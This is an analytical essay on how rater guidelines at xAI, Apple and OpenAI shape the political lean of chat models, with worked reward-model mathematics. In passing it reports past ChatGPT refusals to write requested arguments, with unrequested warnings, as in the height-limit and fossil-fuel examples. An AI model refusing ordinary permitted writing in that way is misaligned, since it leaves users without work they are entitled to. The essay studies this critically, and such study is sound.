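Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 after complaining about "woke" AI. The company calls its raters tutors, and in February 2025 Business Insider reported on xAI's onboarding documents for them. In these documents, according to CBS News, xAI told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in answers from Grok, its chat model. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

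OpenAI's clauses describe what an answer should do on any controversial topic, while xAI's instructions name particular left-wing ideas to watch for. One can defend this as a correction. If a model has learned a left lean from its training text, raters who treat both sides identically may leave the lean in place, and xAI would have to push in the other direction to remove it. But a tutor who looks for progressive assumptions will find more of them than one who looks for assumptions of every kind, and she has no reason to notice when the answers have passed the middle.

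The tutor also has to recognise the ideology. An answer might explain that past housing discrimination still affects how much wealth Black families own. One tutor could regard this as economic history and another as woke ideology. A definition of "woke ideology" would help only if it covered how to treat a factual claim that one political side emphasises.

xAI also had a rule that sounds much like OpenAI's. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", as CBS News quotes it. On its own, this would favour answers that describe a dispute and leave the user to decide. But xAI also told tutors that Grok should not credit both sides of a debate with merit when that is untrue.

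There is a good argument for xAI's rule against false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer that treats the question as open misleads him. OpenAI's published clauses don't clearly require a rater to mark that answer down, but xAI's rule does.

But the rule works only if tutors can tell which debates are one-sided. They can look up the evidence on vaccines. Economists have published studies pointing both ways on whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, and a tutor with firm views might conclude that one camp has no case. Evidence alone cannot settle the abortion debate. Google's rule for LaMDA at least referred raters to expert consensus, while xAI's rule, as CBS News reports it, contains no test for when a side lacks merit.

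*Grok AI*, by the newsletter writer theprattperspective, summarises further instructions from the Business Insider report. According to this summary, tutors were told that racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism were "social phobias" that Grok should avoid unless a user raised them, and that answers in favour of diversity could violate policy. The exact wording and the exceptions are less certain because this is a brief, second-hand account.

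An instruction to avoid a subject unless the user brings it up can be reasonable. Someone who wants a summary of a film does not necessarily want a paragraph on its racial politics. But it is not always clear what counts as bringing a subject up. Suppose a user asks why Black and white residents of Chicago tend to live in different neighbourhoods, mentioning race but not racism. A tutor who applies the instruction literally would prefer an answer about incomes and family ties. Another tutor would say that the question had raised racism, because nobody can explain the pattern without the decades in which banks and landlords turned Black families away.

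Some xAI workers were critical, and one said the general idea seemed to be to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT", after Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". One worker's impression does not establish what the company intended, but tutors did see which answers xAI wanted them to mark down, while users see only the finished model.

xAI could also influence Grok by means other than written instructions. CBS News reports that Musk asked users of X, his social network, for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", and notes that nobody outside the company knows whether xAI trained on the replies. According to a New York Times test summarised by FlowingData (2025), by July 2025 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third.

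By March 2026, xAI was advertising a model that does not grant merit to both sides. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company and Musk promoted Grok 4.20 as "non-woke" and praised it because it "doesn't equivocate". Musk and other users posted Grok's answers on cultural issues beside those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. They chose which answers to post, so the comparison is better evidence of what xAI's supporters wanted from a chat model than of how Grok usually behaved.

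### Apple's guidelines for Transperfect

Apple's case is different, because its guidelines attracted attention for how they had changed. About 200 people in Barcelona rate answers for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. They work for Transperfect, a translation and data company, which calls them annotators. In September 2025, Politico compared the guidelines they had used from 2024 with a version Apple issued in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes around DEI* sets out the findings:

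| Part of the guidelines | Before March 2025 | From March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "Intolerance" and "systemic racism" | Had sections on them | Sections removed |
| List of "sensitive" topics | LGBTQ+ rights, gun control, disputed territories in general | Also diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan |
| Donald Trump | Less detail for annotators | More detail, but no change in how the model should behave |

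In the March version, raters were also asked to pay closer attention to answers about Trump's supporters and about Apple. Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple, reports that more general language about discrimination replaced the term "systemic racism", and that the new version treats "radical" as inflammatory.

MobileSyrup (2025) presented Apple's changes as a reaction to Trump's presidency. The timing fits, and so do the edits on diversity and racism, since the administration was attacking companies over their diversity programmes. The edits on Kashmir, Taiwan and Apple itself fit less well. Kashmir and Taiwan are sensitive subjects for any company that sells phones in India and China, and a company would worry about what its assistant says about it under any president. Politico had evidence of what Apple changed, but the reason is inferred from the timing and subjects of the edits.

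Apple and Transperfect issued strong denials. Apple said that claims it had "shifted this approach or policy are completely false" and that it regularly updates the topics it uses to evaluate its models. Transperfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, said his company had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none of them had changed any policy. 9to5Mac pointed out that Apple did not deny the specific edits, and Politico noted that Shawe had not specified which claims he was denying. AppleInsider thought the story had been twisted into a conspiracy, but it also read the denials as covering a change of "policy" and not the regular updates.

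The denials and Politico's findings can therefore both be accurate. The guidelines were updated more than once a week, so any two versions from different years would differ in many places, and some of the differences would by chance suit whoever was in power. But Apple's stated policy is four broad principles of responsible AI, which Apple could keep unchanged while rewriting what annotators should look for. Annotators work from the detailed guidelines, so an edit to them can affect Apple's models whether or not Apple calls it a policy change.

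The size of that effect is hard to judge. Gun control and vaccines are now on the same list, although the main dispute over guns is about values and law, while vaccine safety is mostly a matter of evidence. The label would make answers on vaccines more accurate if annotators take "sensitive" to mean that they should check the facts with extra care, but it would encourage false balance if they think it means an answer should not take a side. Politico compared the instructions, and nobody has shown that Apple Intelligence's answers changed after March.

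### One question under xAI's rules and OpenAI's

xAI gave tutors an unusually definite instruction on one question: "Is it possible to be racist against white people?" The answer, according to theprattperspective's summary, should be "a hard yes". OpenAI's 2023 clauses do not mention the question, so any verdict under them is an inference from the general rules about controversial topics.

People who disagree about this question often agree on the facts. Hardly anyone denies that a person can dislike white people or refuse to hire them because of their race. The dispute is over the word. In everyday use, racism means prejudice or discrimination based on race, and the answer is plainly yes. Some scholars and activists reserve the word for prejudice that a society's institutions support, and on that definition many of them would answer no for the United States. Three possible answers would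 probably fare as follows:

| Answer | Under xAI's tutor instructions | Under OpenAI's 2023 clauses (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, because racism is prejudice based on race and anyone can be its target | Preferred | Marked down for choosing one definition |
| It depends on the definition, followed by an account of both | Marked down as equivocation | Preferred |
| No, because racism requires institutional power | Marked down | Marked down for choosing one definition |

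Only the "hard yes" comes from the reporting on xAI. The two lower verdicts in that column follow from it and from the rule against claiming that both sides have merit when they do not.

The case for OpenAI's likely preference is that ChatGPT was supposed to describe the viewpoints of people and movements without trying to pick the correct one. Serious people use both definitions of racism, and each definition tends to go with a political side. A rater could also cite the clause on breaking up loaded questions. ChatGPT could then explain that white people can experience racial prejudice, that American discrimination law protects them too, and that people disagree about whether to call such prejudice racism.

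An OpenAI rater who knew only the everyday meaning might have reached a different verdict, seeing no controversy and preferring the plain "yes" as a correct answer to a factual question. The published clauses allow that reading, though OpenAI may have discussed such cases with raters in its weekly meetings.

xAI's instruction has a reasonable defence as well. Most people who ask the question use the word in its everyday sense, and an answer that begins with "it depends" may seem to them to evade something obvious. On this view, giving the academic definition equal space is itself a kind of false balance. The weakness of the defence is that the evidence cannot show which definition is right, as it can show that vaccines do not cause autism. By requiring a "hard yes", xAI decided a dispute about language for its tutors and treated the result as a fact. A user who already believed the answer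 was yes would also have his view confirmed, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against imposing an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias.

The two companies' raters might disagree even about a compromise, such as an answer that begins with "Yes, in the ordinary sense of the word" and adds one sentence about scholars who define racism differently. OpenAI's rater could accept it because it describes both views. xAI's tutor would have to decide whether the extra sentence makes the yes less than hard. If tutors usually decided that it did, the reward model would learn to score the answer higher without it, and Grok would tend to drop similar qualifications on questions no tutor had rated.

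## From rater guidelines to published model specifications

OpenAI wrote its 2023 guidelines for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, and outsiders saw only three pages of them. In May 2024 it began publishing the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It had revised the Spec at least six times by the end of October 2026. The Spec settles some of the political questions that the 2023 pages left to raters, such as how much space a minority view deserves. Language models now also use it to judge answers.

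### The first draft, May 2024

OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024) as guidance for "researchers and data labelers" who create data for RLHF. The company had not yet used the text in that form, but had based parts of it on existing RLHF documentation. It was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the text.

The draft separates rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which can be changed by users and by businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Political neutrality is a default, so a magazine could set up a conservative or a socialist assistant for its readers. A rater who sees a one-sided answer therefore has to check first whether a user or business asked for one.

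Under the default called "Assume an objective point of view", the model should have no personal opinions and should avoid loaded terms unless quoting or citing someone. It should describe the significant perspectives on a topic, particularly those that reliable sources support, and give the strongest reasoning for each. It should explain how much support each view has and give each one attention in proportion.

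The last instruction adds the most to the 2023 pages, which told raters only that ChatGPT should describe some viewpoints. A rater unsure whether the cause of global warming counts as controversial could now mark down an answer that gives natural cycles half the space. The instruction is less useful for abortion, because "support" could mean in opinion polls, in the law or among philosophers, and these differ. The rater must still decide whether "fetus" or "unborn child" is the loaded term.

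A second default was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The model should inform people without trying to influence them. If the facts conflict with a user's view, it should present the facts but acknowledge that the user can believe whatever they want. OpenAI conceded that information alone may influence someone, and for such cases it compared the model to an honest employee advising a manager.

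OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) prints the full example for this default, in which a user believes the Earth is flat. The model first replies that some people believe this but that the scientific consensus is that the Earth is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, the model ideally replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade. In the reply OpenAI marks as non-ideal, the model apologises, declines to agree and calls the claim a misconception.

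The rejected reply is true and fairly polite. A rater who learned from this example would reward a model for backing off after one correction, and might do the same when a user insists that vaccines cause autism. In the rule's defence, the model has already given the correct answer once, and repeating it seldom persuades anyone. OpenAI evidently saw the problem, since it specifically asked for feedback on this principle, including how to avoid reinforcing misinformation and who or what should determine the facts.

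The draft omits both the 2023 instruction to break loaded questions into simpler informational ones and the ban on content that attempts to influence the political process.

### The 2025 versions

OpenAI presented the February 2025 version of its Model Spec as a commitment to intellectual freedom. It wanted the model to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda, and held that no idea was off limits for discussion unless the model would cause significant harm. *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quoted the announcement but added that the Spec was "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral", citing its rules against praising violent extremist agendas and demeaning protected groups.

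Few people would want OpenAI to drop either rule, but a rater's own politics can affect which movements they judge extremist and which remarks about a group they judge demeaning.

The February version also had a narrower rule about political influence, which the blogger thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as a ban on facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". The rule should easily allow a letter to a senator, but it presumably covers, for example, a request for hundreds of misleading messages, each tailored to the fears of a different group of voters.

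By October 2025, the Spec also contained a section called "Don't have an agenda". In this version, OpenAI (2025) counts selective emphasis, the omission of viewpoints and a refusal to engage with controversial topics as possible ways of steering a user. A rater in 2023 could treat a refusal as the cautious choice, but under the newer text she has a reason to mark it down. The changes since 2023 look like this:

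| Issue | 2023 excerpt | May 2024 draft | 2025 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which views to describe | Some viewpoints of people and movements | Significant views, with attention matched to their support | Significant views, with attention matched to acceptance and evidence |
| Argument for one side | Write it unless it is inflammatory or dangerous | Generally write it, from any point of the spectrum | Generally write it, even in favour of Stalin |
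| Refusing a contested topic | Normally discuss "culture war" topics | Keep any refusal to a sentence and don't preach | Refusal may itself be a form of steering |
| Political influence | No content attempting to influence the political process | No equivalent | No targeted manipulation of political views |

The October text also gives different instructions for different types of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should clearly state that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide are wrong.

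OpenAI's approach handles false balance better than xAI's instruction to its tutors, because it at least distinguishes disputes that evidence can settle from disputes about values. But many political disputes involve both, including the one over transgender women in sport. The exception for human rights is even harder to apply. Opponents of abortion often believe it violates the right to life, while supporters of legal abortion believe a ban violates women's rights. A rater who accepted either view could conclude that the model should stop being neutral. Judging by its two examples, OpenAI presumably meant the exception for cases on which almost everyone agrees, but which cases qualify will change as public opinion changes.

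### What the worked examples teach

OpenAI's examples probably guide raters more than the general wording does, because they show finished answers. Several of the answers OpenAI rejects resemble the ones conservatives complained about in 2022 and 2023.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender a person to prevent a nuclear war, and wants only "Yes" or "No". OpenAI wants "Yes" and rejects a reply that calls the question complex. ChatGPT had failed a similar test about a racial slur shortly after its release. In another example, a user asks whether it is ok to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI wants a cheerful "Absolutely!" and rejects an answer about marginalised communities and the work that remains, because of its "heavy-handed emphasis on critical reflection and activism".

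In a third example, the user asks for an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys. The compliant answer simply makes the argument. The rejected answer is a refusal, with a warning that height limits could prevent cities from growing sustainably, much like ChatGPT's past responses to requests about fossil fuels.

The 2023 rules made an exception for ideas that led to massive loss of life, which a rater could reasonably have taken to include Stalin's. In the October 2025 version, the model should write an argument for why Stalin was a good leader, and refusing is a violation. The approved answer first notes that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. OpenAI had wanted the fossil-fuel argument "without qualifiers", so a rater now has one example with a caveat and one without, and must decide which example to follow for, say, an argument in favor of the invasion of Iraq.

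An approved answer can also have a slight lean. When asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model gives three sentences to each side. It writes that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue" and that governments can use the money to improve people's lives. It then writes that the taxes "may have unintended economic consequences" and that "opponents suggest" they could discourage investment. The benefits sound more certain than the drawbacks. An economist might defend this, since the revenue from a tax rise is usually easier to predict than its effect on growth, but a conservative reader could object that only his side's case is hedged so heavily. If raters or a model grader use the answer as an example of balance, they may copy its hedging along with its structure.

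OpenAI approves two answers to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the model says it has no opinions but can present several perspectives. In the other, it says it believes the topic is complex, summarises both camps and asks what the user thinks. Neither answer takes a side, so OpenAI evidently cares more about avoiding that than about banning the word "believe". DeepMind's rule against claiming opinions might have excluded that word.

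The model may also try to persuade a user who asks to be persuaded. In the approved response to "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", it argues that taxes play a crucial role in a functioning society. In 2024, OpenAI had described changing a user's perspective as an explicit non-goal. Under the October text, the model still should not try to persuade users unasked, even when a theory has no evidence behind it.

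### Neutrality and the user's own politics in 2026

Users can still ask for a partisan answer, but OpenAI now defines more clearly what counts as asking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, requires an explicit instruction to change the default on objectivity, whereas context alone can change a guideline about tone, so a user who jokes may get jokes back. OpenAI also commits to never using hidden system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

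OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. It removed most of the detailed style guidance but kept the instruction to approach questions objectively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model should not infer that a user wants a particular perspective merely from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

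In a new example, a user who said in an earlier conversation that he is a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to federal agencies. The good answer gives the supporters' view that the decision checks agency power and the critics' view that it weakens expert regulation. The bad answer begins by telling him that the conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs.

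Timoneda's scripted conversations tested almost this situation, and OpenAI's GPT mirrored the user's politics on abortion. The new rule clearly prohibits that, although OpenAI trained the models he tested before it published the example. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi agrees that calling oneself a Democrat is not a request for biased coverage, but complains more broadly that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. A more difficult case would be the Democrat asking what he should tell his relatives about the ruling, since he probably wants a Democratic argument but has not explicitly asked for one.

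A smaller revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The change is relevant to the loaded questions that ChatGPT was supposed to break up under the 2023 guidelines.

### The public survey of 2025

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people to learn whether those outside the company agreed with its rules, as part of a project it calls collective alignment. It used prompts for which the ideal answer may be a matter of opinion. According to OpenAI, each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts and saw four answers to each. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions about how best to respond, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, scored grading criteria that OpenAI had written, and added criteria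 of their own.

The explanations are especially useful for political prompts, because a ranking alone doesn't show whether someone who put an answer about gun control first thought it was fair or simply agreed with it. Written reasons and criteria help to distinguish the two. The choice of whom to ask still matters, because a pooled ranking favours the views of whichever side has more people in the sample. Stray and colleagues avoid this by measuring approval separately on each side.

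In its release notes for September 2025, OpenAI credits the project with several improvements to the Spec, including some to "Seek the truth together", which contains the rules on objectivity. OpenAI does not list these improvements, and the only clarification it describes in that section concerns the confidentiality of system and developer messages. The core of the political default in the October version remained close to the 2024 draft. The model should describe the significant views, make the strongest case for each and give each attention in proportion to its support.

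### When a model applies the rules

OpenAI compared the participants' reasoning with the explanations of its Model Spec Ranker, a model that grades answers against the Spec. Such a grader receives a prompt, one or more answers and the written rules, and returns a score or a ranking, which OpenAI can use to test or train a chat model. A developer can also use *deliberative alignment*, which trains the chat model itself to reason about the written rules before it answers. OpenAI mentions this technique in its March 2026 post but cautions that it is not a complete solution.

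The main advantage of a model grader is that it applies the text more uniformly than a group of human raters, because one grader can judge every answer with only some random variation. The developer can also set it up to look at requests for poems about Trump and Biden side by side. When the rules change, the developer can rerun the grader on old answers in much less time than it would take to instruct hundreds of people and collect new ratings.

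But an AI grader still has to interpret "significant views" and "loaded terms", and it does so based on its training text and earlier human ratings. If it has learned to treat "fetus" as the neutral word, it will probably rate answers with that word higher every time. Human raters disagree about such things, which limits the effect of any one person's politics.

In a standard reward model, the difference between two answers' scores approaches the natural logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first. If 60 percent of human raters prefer one of two wordings, the odds are 60 to 40 and the difference in score is about 0.4. If a single grader chooses the same wording 99 percent of the time, the difference is about 4.6, more than eleven times as large. Tuning would then push the chat model much harder towards that wording, although the grader may have had only a slight reason to prefer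 it.

A group of human raters who share the same politics would produce the same effect, so graders are not necessarily more slanted than people. A developer can also test a grader for this effect more easily than it can question every rater. Comparing the Ranker with a broad sample of the public is one reasonable check, provided people on the left and on the right are considered separately.

OpenAI's tests of adherence to the Spec can't replace such a check. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI reported significant improvements over its best system of the previous May, but acknowledged that policy changes might account for some of them. Its Model Spec Evals, released in March 2026, cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. With so few examples per statement, the evals can detect a model that states an opinion on taxes, but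 are less likely to detect one that treats Republican requests slightly worse than Democratic ones.

Anthropic gives its model graders a different kind of text. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes Anthropic's approach as a written "constitution" of principles that guides its models and makes their values more transparent. In his review of the October Spec, thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Claude's trait about abortion and gun control reflects that emphasis. A grader applying the trait to a question about taxes must infer what such a character would say, whereas OpenAI's grader can consult an approved answer. The trait leaves more to the grader's judgement, but the approved answer may pass on a small slant of its own.

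### What remains unpublished

The Spec is much longer than the 2023 excerpt, but it is not the complete set of instructions, and it refers to more detailed policies. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the public version may not include every detail but is "fully consistent" with the behaviour OpenAI intends. In March 2026, the company said that the Spec does not describe all of OpenAI's training or every internal policy distinction, and that much of it summarises other work inside the company.

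By then, OpenAI had also changed its description of the Spec's audience. It named people as the main audience and listed employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, but not the data labelers mentioned in the 2024 draft. Labelers may still work from the Spec, from longer manuals based on it, or from both, but the public text does not make clear which.

The missing manuals matter most for political questions because the public rules depend on terms such as "significant" and "reliable sources". A manual might list the outlets that count as reliable, or explain how to treat a claim that one party makes and most experts reject. Two companies could publish the same paragraph on objectivity and give their raters different lists. A developer can also change these instructions often without changing its stated policy, as Apple's case showed. Outsiders can compare successive editions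 of the Spec, but they have no similar record of the instructions that raters and graders use to apply it.

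## How raters' judgements turn into a political lean

A guideline telling raters not to take sides governs only one step in a model's training. Before a rater reads anything, the developer chooses the prompts and the model writes the candidate answers. After the rater chooses between them, software combines that choice with thousands of others and tunes the model on the result. A political lean can enter at any of these steps, and the tuning can make a small lean much larger.

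### Prompts and candidate answers

About four fifths of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website, and raters wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these customers did not represent everyone who uses language models, since OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that started with its own employees and their networks. The researchers used at most 200 prompts per customer, which stopped any one person from dominating the data but would not prevent a skew if most customers shared a political outlook.

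Suppose customers ask for arguments for gun control ten times as often as arguments against it. The model then gets detailed feedback on what makes a good argument for gun control, but has to generalise from loosely related examples when arguing against it. ChatGPT may have refused to write the Trump poem because of a bad generalisation of this kind, in which caution about abusive text spread to Trump's name.

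A rater can also choose only among the answers on her screen. Asked what a country should do about gun violence, a model might write one fluent answer that recommends stricter laws and one clumsy answer that recommends more policing. A rater who cares only about good writing will pick the first, and her choice will push the reward model towards favouring stricter gun laws as well as good writing.

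### Recognising a contested topic

A rule about controversial topics has no effect unless the rater notices that a topic is controversial. OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT's raters partly tested for this. Applicants had to flag the same texts as the researchers, including any that could "elicit strong negative feelings", such as political material. The researchers also graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

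This kind of test selects applicants who agree with the researchers about which claims are sensitive. If the researchers thought a claim was obviously true but half the country disputed it, an applicant who flagged it as sensitive would have lost marks.

The same rater may judge a neutral answer differently at different times. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chat models. One person rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 out of 100 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind at the time.

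This was one of 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. The researchers attributed 14 to opinions formed on the spot and 25 to the rater having no real opinion, as with the person who scored an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. A fifth of all the pairs of near-identical exchanges they examined in PRISM had scores at least 15 points apart, which is a better guide.

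Raters' judgements also depend on wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a more technical version of the same request. On pairs of requests with equivalent meaning, 16.7 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Neither dataset tested politically loaded synonyms, but the choice between "illegal alien" and "undocumented immigrant" very likely affects ratings too.

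Purely random inconsistency would weaken a political lean, because it pulls a 60–40 split among raters towards 50–50. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ideology and demographics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer who dropped these raters would not obviously be dropping one political side. But the developer would probably get a stricter model, and strictness can have a political effect if raters see harm more readily in one side's requests.

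Consistency checks also miss raters who consistently apply different standards. One rater may always take "balanced" to mean giving each side the same number of words, while another always takes it to mean giving each side the space its evidence deserves. Both would pass a test that asked them to rate the same answer twice.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians first used for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

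$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices. The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, which equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A. If raters prefer A by 60 to 40, the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

The formula assumes that each answer has the same score for all raters and that raters differ only by chance. This is reasonable for a question about grammar. On abortion, however, 60 out of 100 raters might always prefer answer A and the other 40 always prefer answer B. The reward model would then get a score gap of 0.405, the same as if all 100 raters were undecided and each had a 60% chance of choosing A.

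The reward gap depends on how a developer combines several ratings of the same pair. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, current practice is to train reward models to predict the majority's choice. If five raters judge each pair, and each has a 60 percent chance of preferring A, the majority prefers A about 68 percent of the time and the gap grows to 0.77. InstructGPT mostly avoided this because OpenAI collected only one rating for most comparisons, so ratings over many similar prompts would still split about 60 to 40.

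Developers may also remove or give less weight to items on which raters disagree. If a pair splits raters 60 to 40, two raters chosen at random agree only 52 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. A filter based on agreement would therefore remove many honest political disagreements along with the careless ratings. The reward model would then have to score the most divisive questions by generalizing from easier ones.

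### From scores to answers

In the last stage, an algorithm raises the chat model's scores but penalises it for moving too far from the model it started with, which researchers call the reference policy. For InstructGPT this was the model after training on demonstrations. Leaving aside a term that OpenAI added to preserve other abilities, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

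Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π is the probability that the tuned model gives that answer, and π_ref is the probability that the reference policy gives it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

At the optimum, this expression has the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than another, the algorithm could improve the average by making that answer a little more likely. Rearranging gives

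$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and 60 percent of raters prefer A, then with β = 1 the tuned model gives A 60 percent of the time and simply reproduces the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 are raised to the tenth power, which makes them about 58 to 1, and the tuned model gives A about 98 percent of the time. Even a slight majority has a visible effect:

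| Raters who prefer A | Gap in reward | Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | Tuned model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 0.080 | 52% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 98% |

For InstructGPT, OpenAI set β to 0.02. With that value, the formula turns a 60–40 split into odds of more than 600 million to one. A real model shouldn't be expected to reach such odds, because the formula assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly, that training continues until it brings no further gain, and that there are only two possible answers. OpenAI stopped after 256,000 practice answers, and the term left out above also limits how far the model shifts. The calculation therefore indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

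The reference policy's lean also carries over, because the formula multiplies it by the effect of the ratings. If the reference policy gives A 70 percent of the time and raters are evenly split, the tuned model still gives A 70 percent of the time. This supports the argument behind xAI's instructions to its tutors, that even-handed raters may leave an inherited lean in place. But raters can easily overcorrect. With β = 0.1, the lean disappears if about 52 percent of raters prefer B. If 55 percent do, the tuned model gives A only 24 percent of the time.

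### When the guideline favours a balanced answer

A neutrality guideline is meant to make raters prefer a third answer, C, which describes both sides. Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer C to A, while A still beats B by 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that about 86 percent prefer C to B. If the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, the tuned model with β = 1 gives C 71 percent of the time, A 18 percent and B 12 percent. With β = 0.1, it gives a one-sided answer about once in a million responses.

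The guideline works very well in this example, but only if the reference policy sometimes writes an answer like C. If the probability of C starts at zero, multiplying it by any reward leaves it at zero. The demonstrations that raters write in the earlier stage therefore matter, because a model can first learn from them to give balanced answers.

The example also assumes there is only one balanced answer. Suppose there are two that are equally neutral under the guideline, but one says "fetus" and the other says "unborn child". If 60 percent of raters find the "fetus" answer more natural, the tuned model with β = 0.1 will again choose it over the other about 98 percent of the time. The guideline has then removed the stated opinion but left a lean in the wording.

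Raters may like balanced answers even without a guideline. In a survey of Americans by Stray and colleagues, balanced answers had an average approval of 0.69 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.68 among those on the conservative side, on a scale from 0 to 1. One-sided answers averaged about 0.75 among people on the side they supported and less than 0.5 among those on the other. Based on these averages, a mixed group of raters would give the balanced answer the highest approval unless more than about 78 percent of them were on one side. This is only a rough guide, because participants scored answers individually instead of choosing between them, and some issues differed from the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side.

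Some of these losses came from people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there were "not two sides of this coin". Asking raters a different question can reduce the problem. When Stray and colleagues asked whether an answer was fair instead of whether participants approved of it, the balanced answer scored at most 2 percent lower than the one-sided answer participants agreed with. A developer who wants neutrality should probably ask raters about fairness, not just which answer they prefer.

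### Who the raters were

OpenAI's account of InstructGPT is still unusually detailed about its raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data company. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree, but OpenAI did not ask about their politics.

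If the raters who did not answer were similar, most of InstructGPT's raters could not vote in American elections, and a scale from Democrat to Republican would describe many of them poorly. They may have followed American guidelines on abortion or gun control as outsiders, relying more on the researchers' examples. The part of the instructions that OpenAI printed, which raters used in the final evaluations but not in training, names only one politician, Hillary Clinton. It tells raters that an answer should not say she has served time in prison and should correct a user who assumes she has. The instruction is factually correct, but a rater who learned from it alone would have practised correcting a falsehood about a Democrat but not one about a Republican.

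A second group of contractors, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, slightly more than the first group's 72.6 percent. The researchers also divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent for raters in the training groups and only slightly lower, 69.6 percent, for those in the fifth, so the scores did not depend heavily on a few individuals. But these are averages over all prompts, and raters could still have disagreed sharply on the few political ones.

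Newer public datasets do not fill the gap. Stray and colleagues note that PRISM does not record its participants' positions on political issues and that Community Alignment, another large dataset, has no political prompts. Their own data link each person's positions to their ratings and show that "liberal" and "conservative" are crude labels for raters. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were nearly unrelated to the main left–right divide, and many people took the liberal side on one issue and the conservative side on another. A mostly liberal group of raters would therefore not push a model left on every topic.

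### Training on partisan ratings

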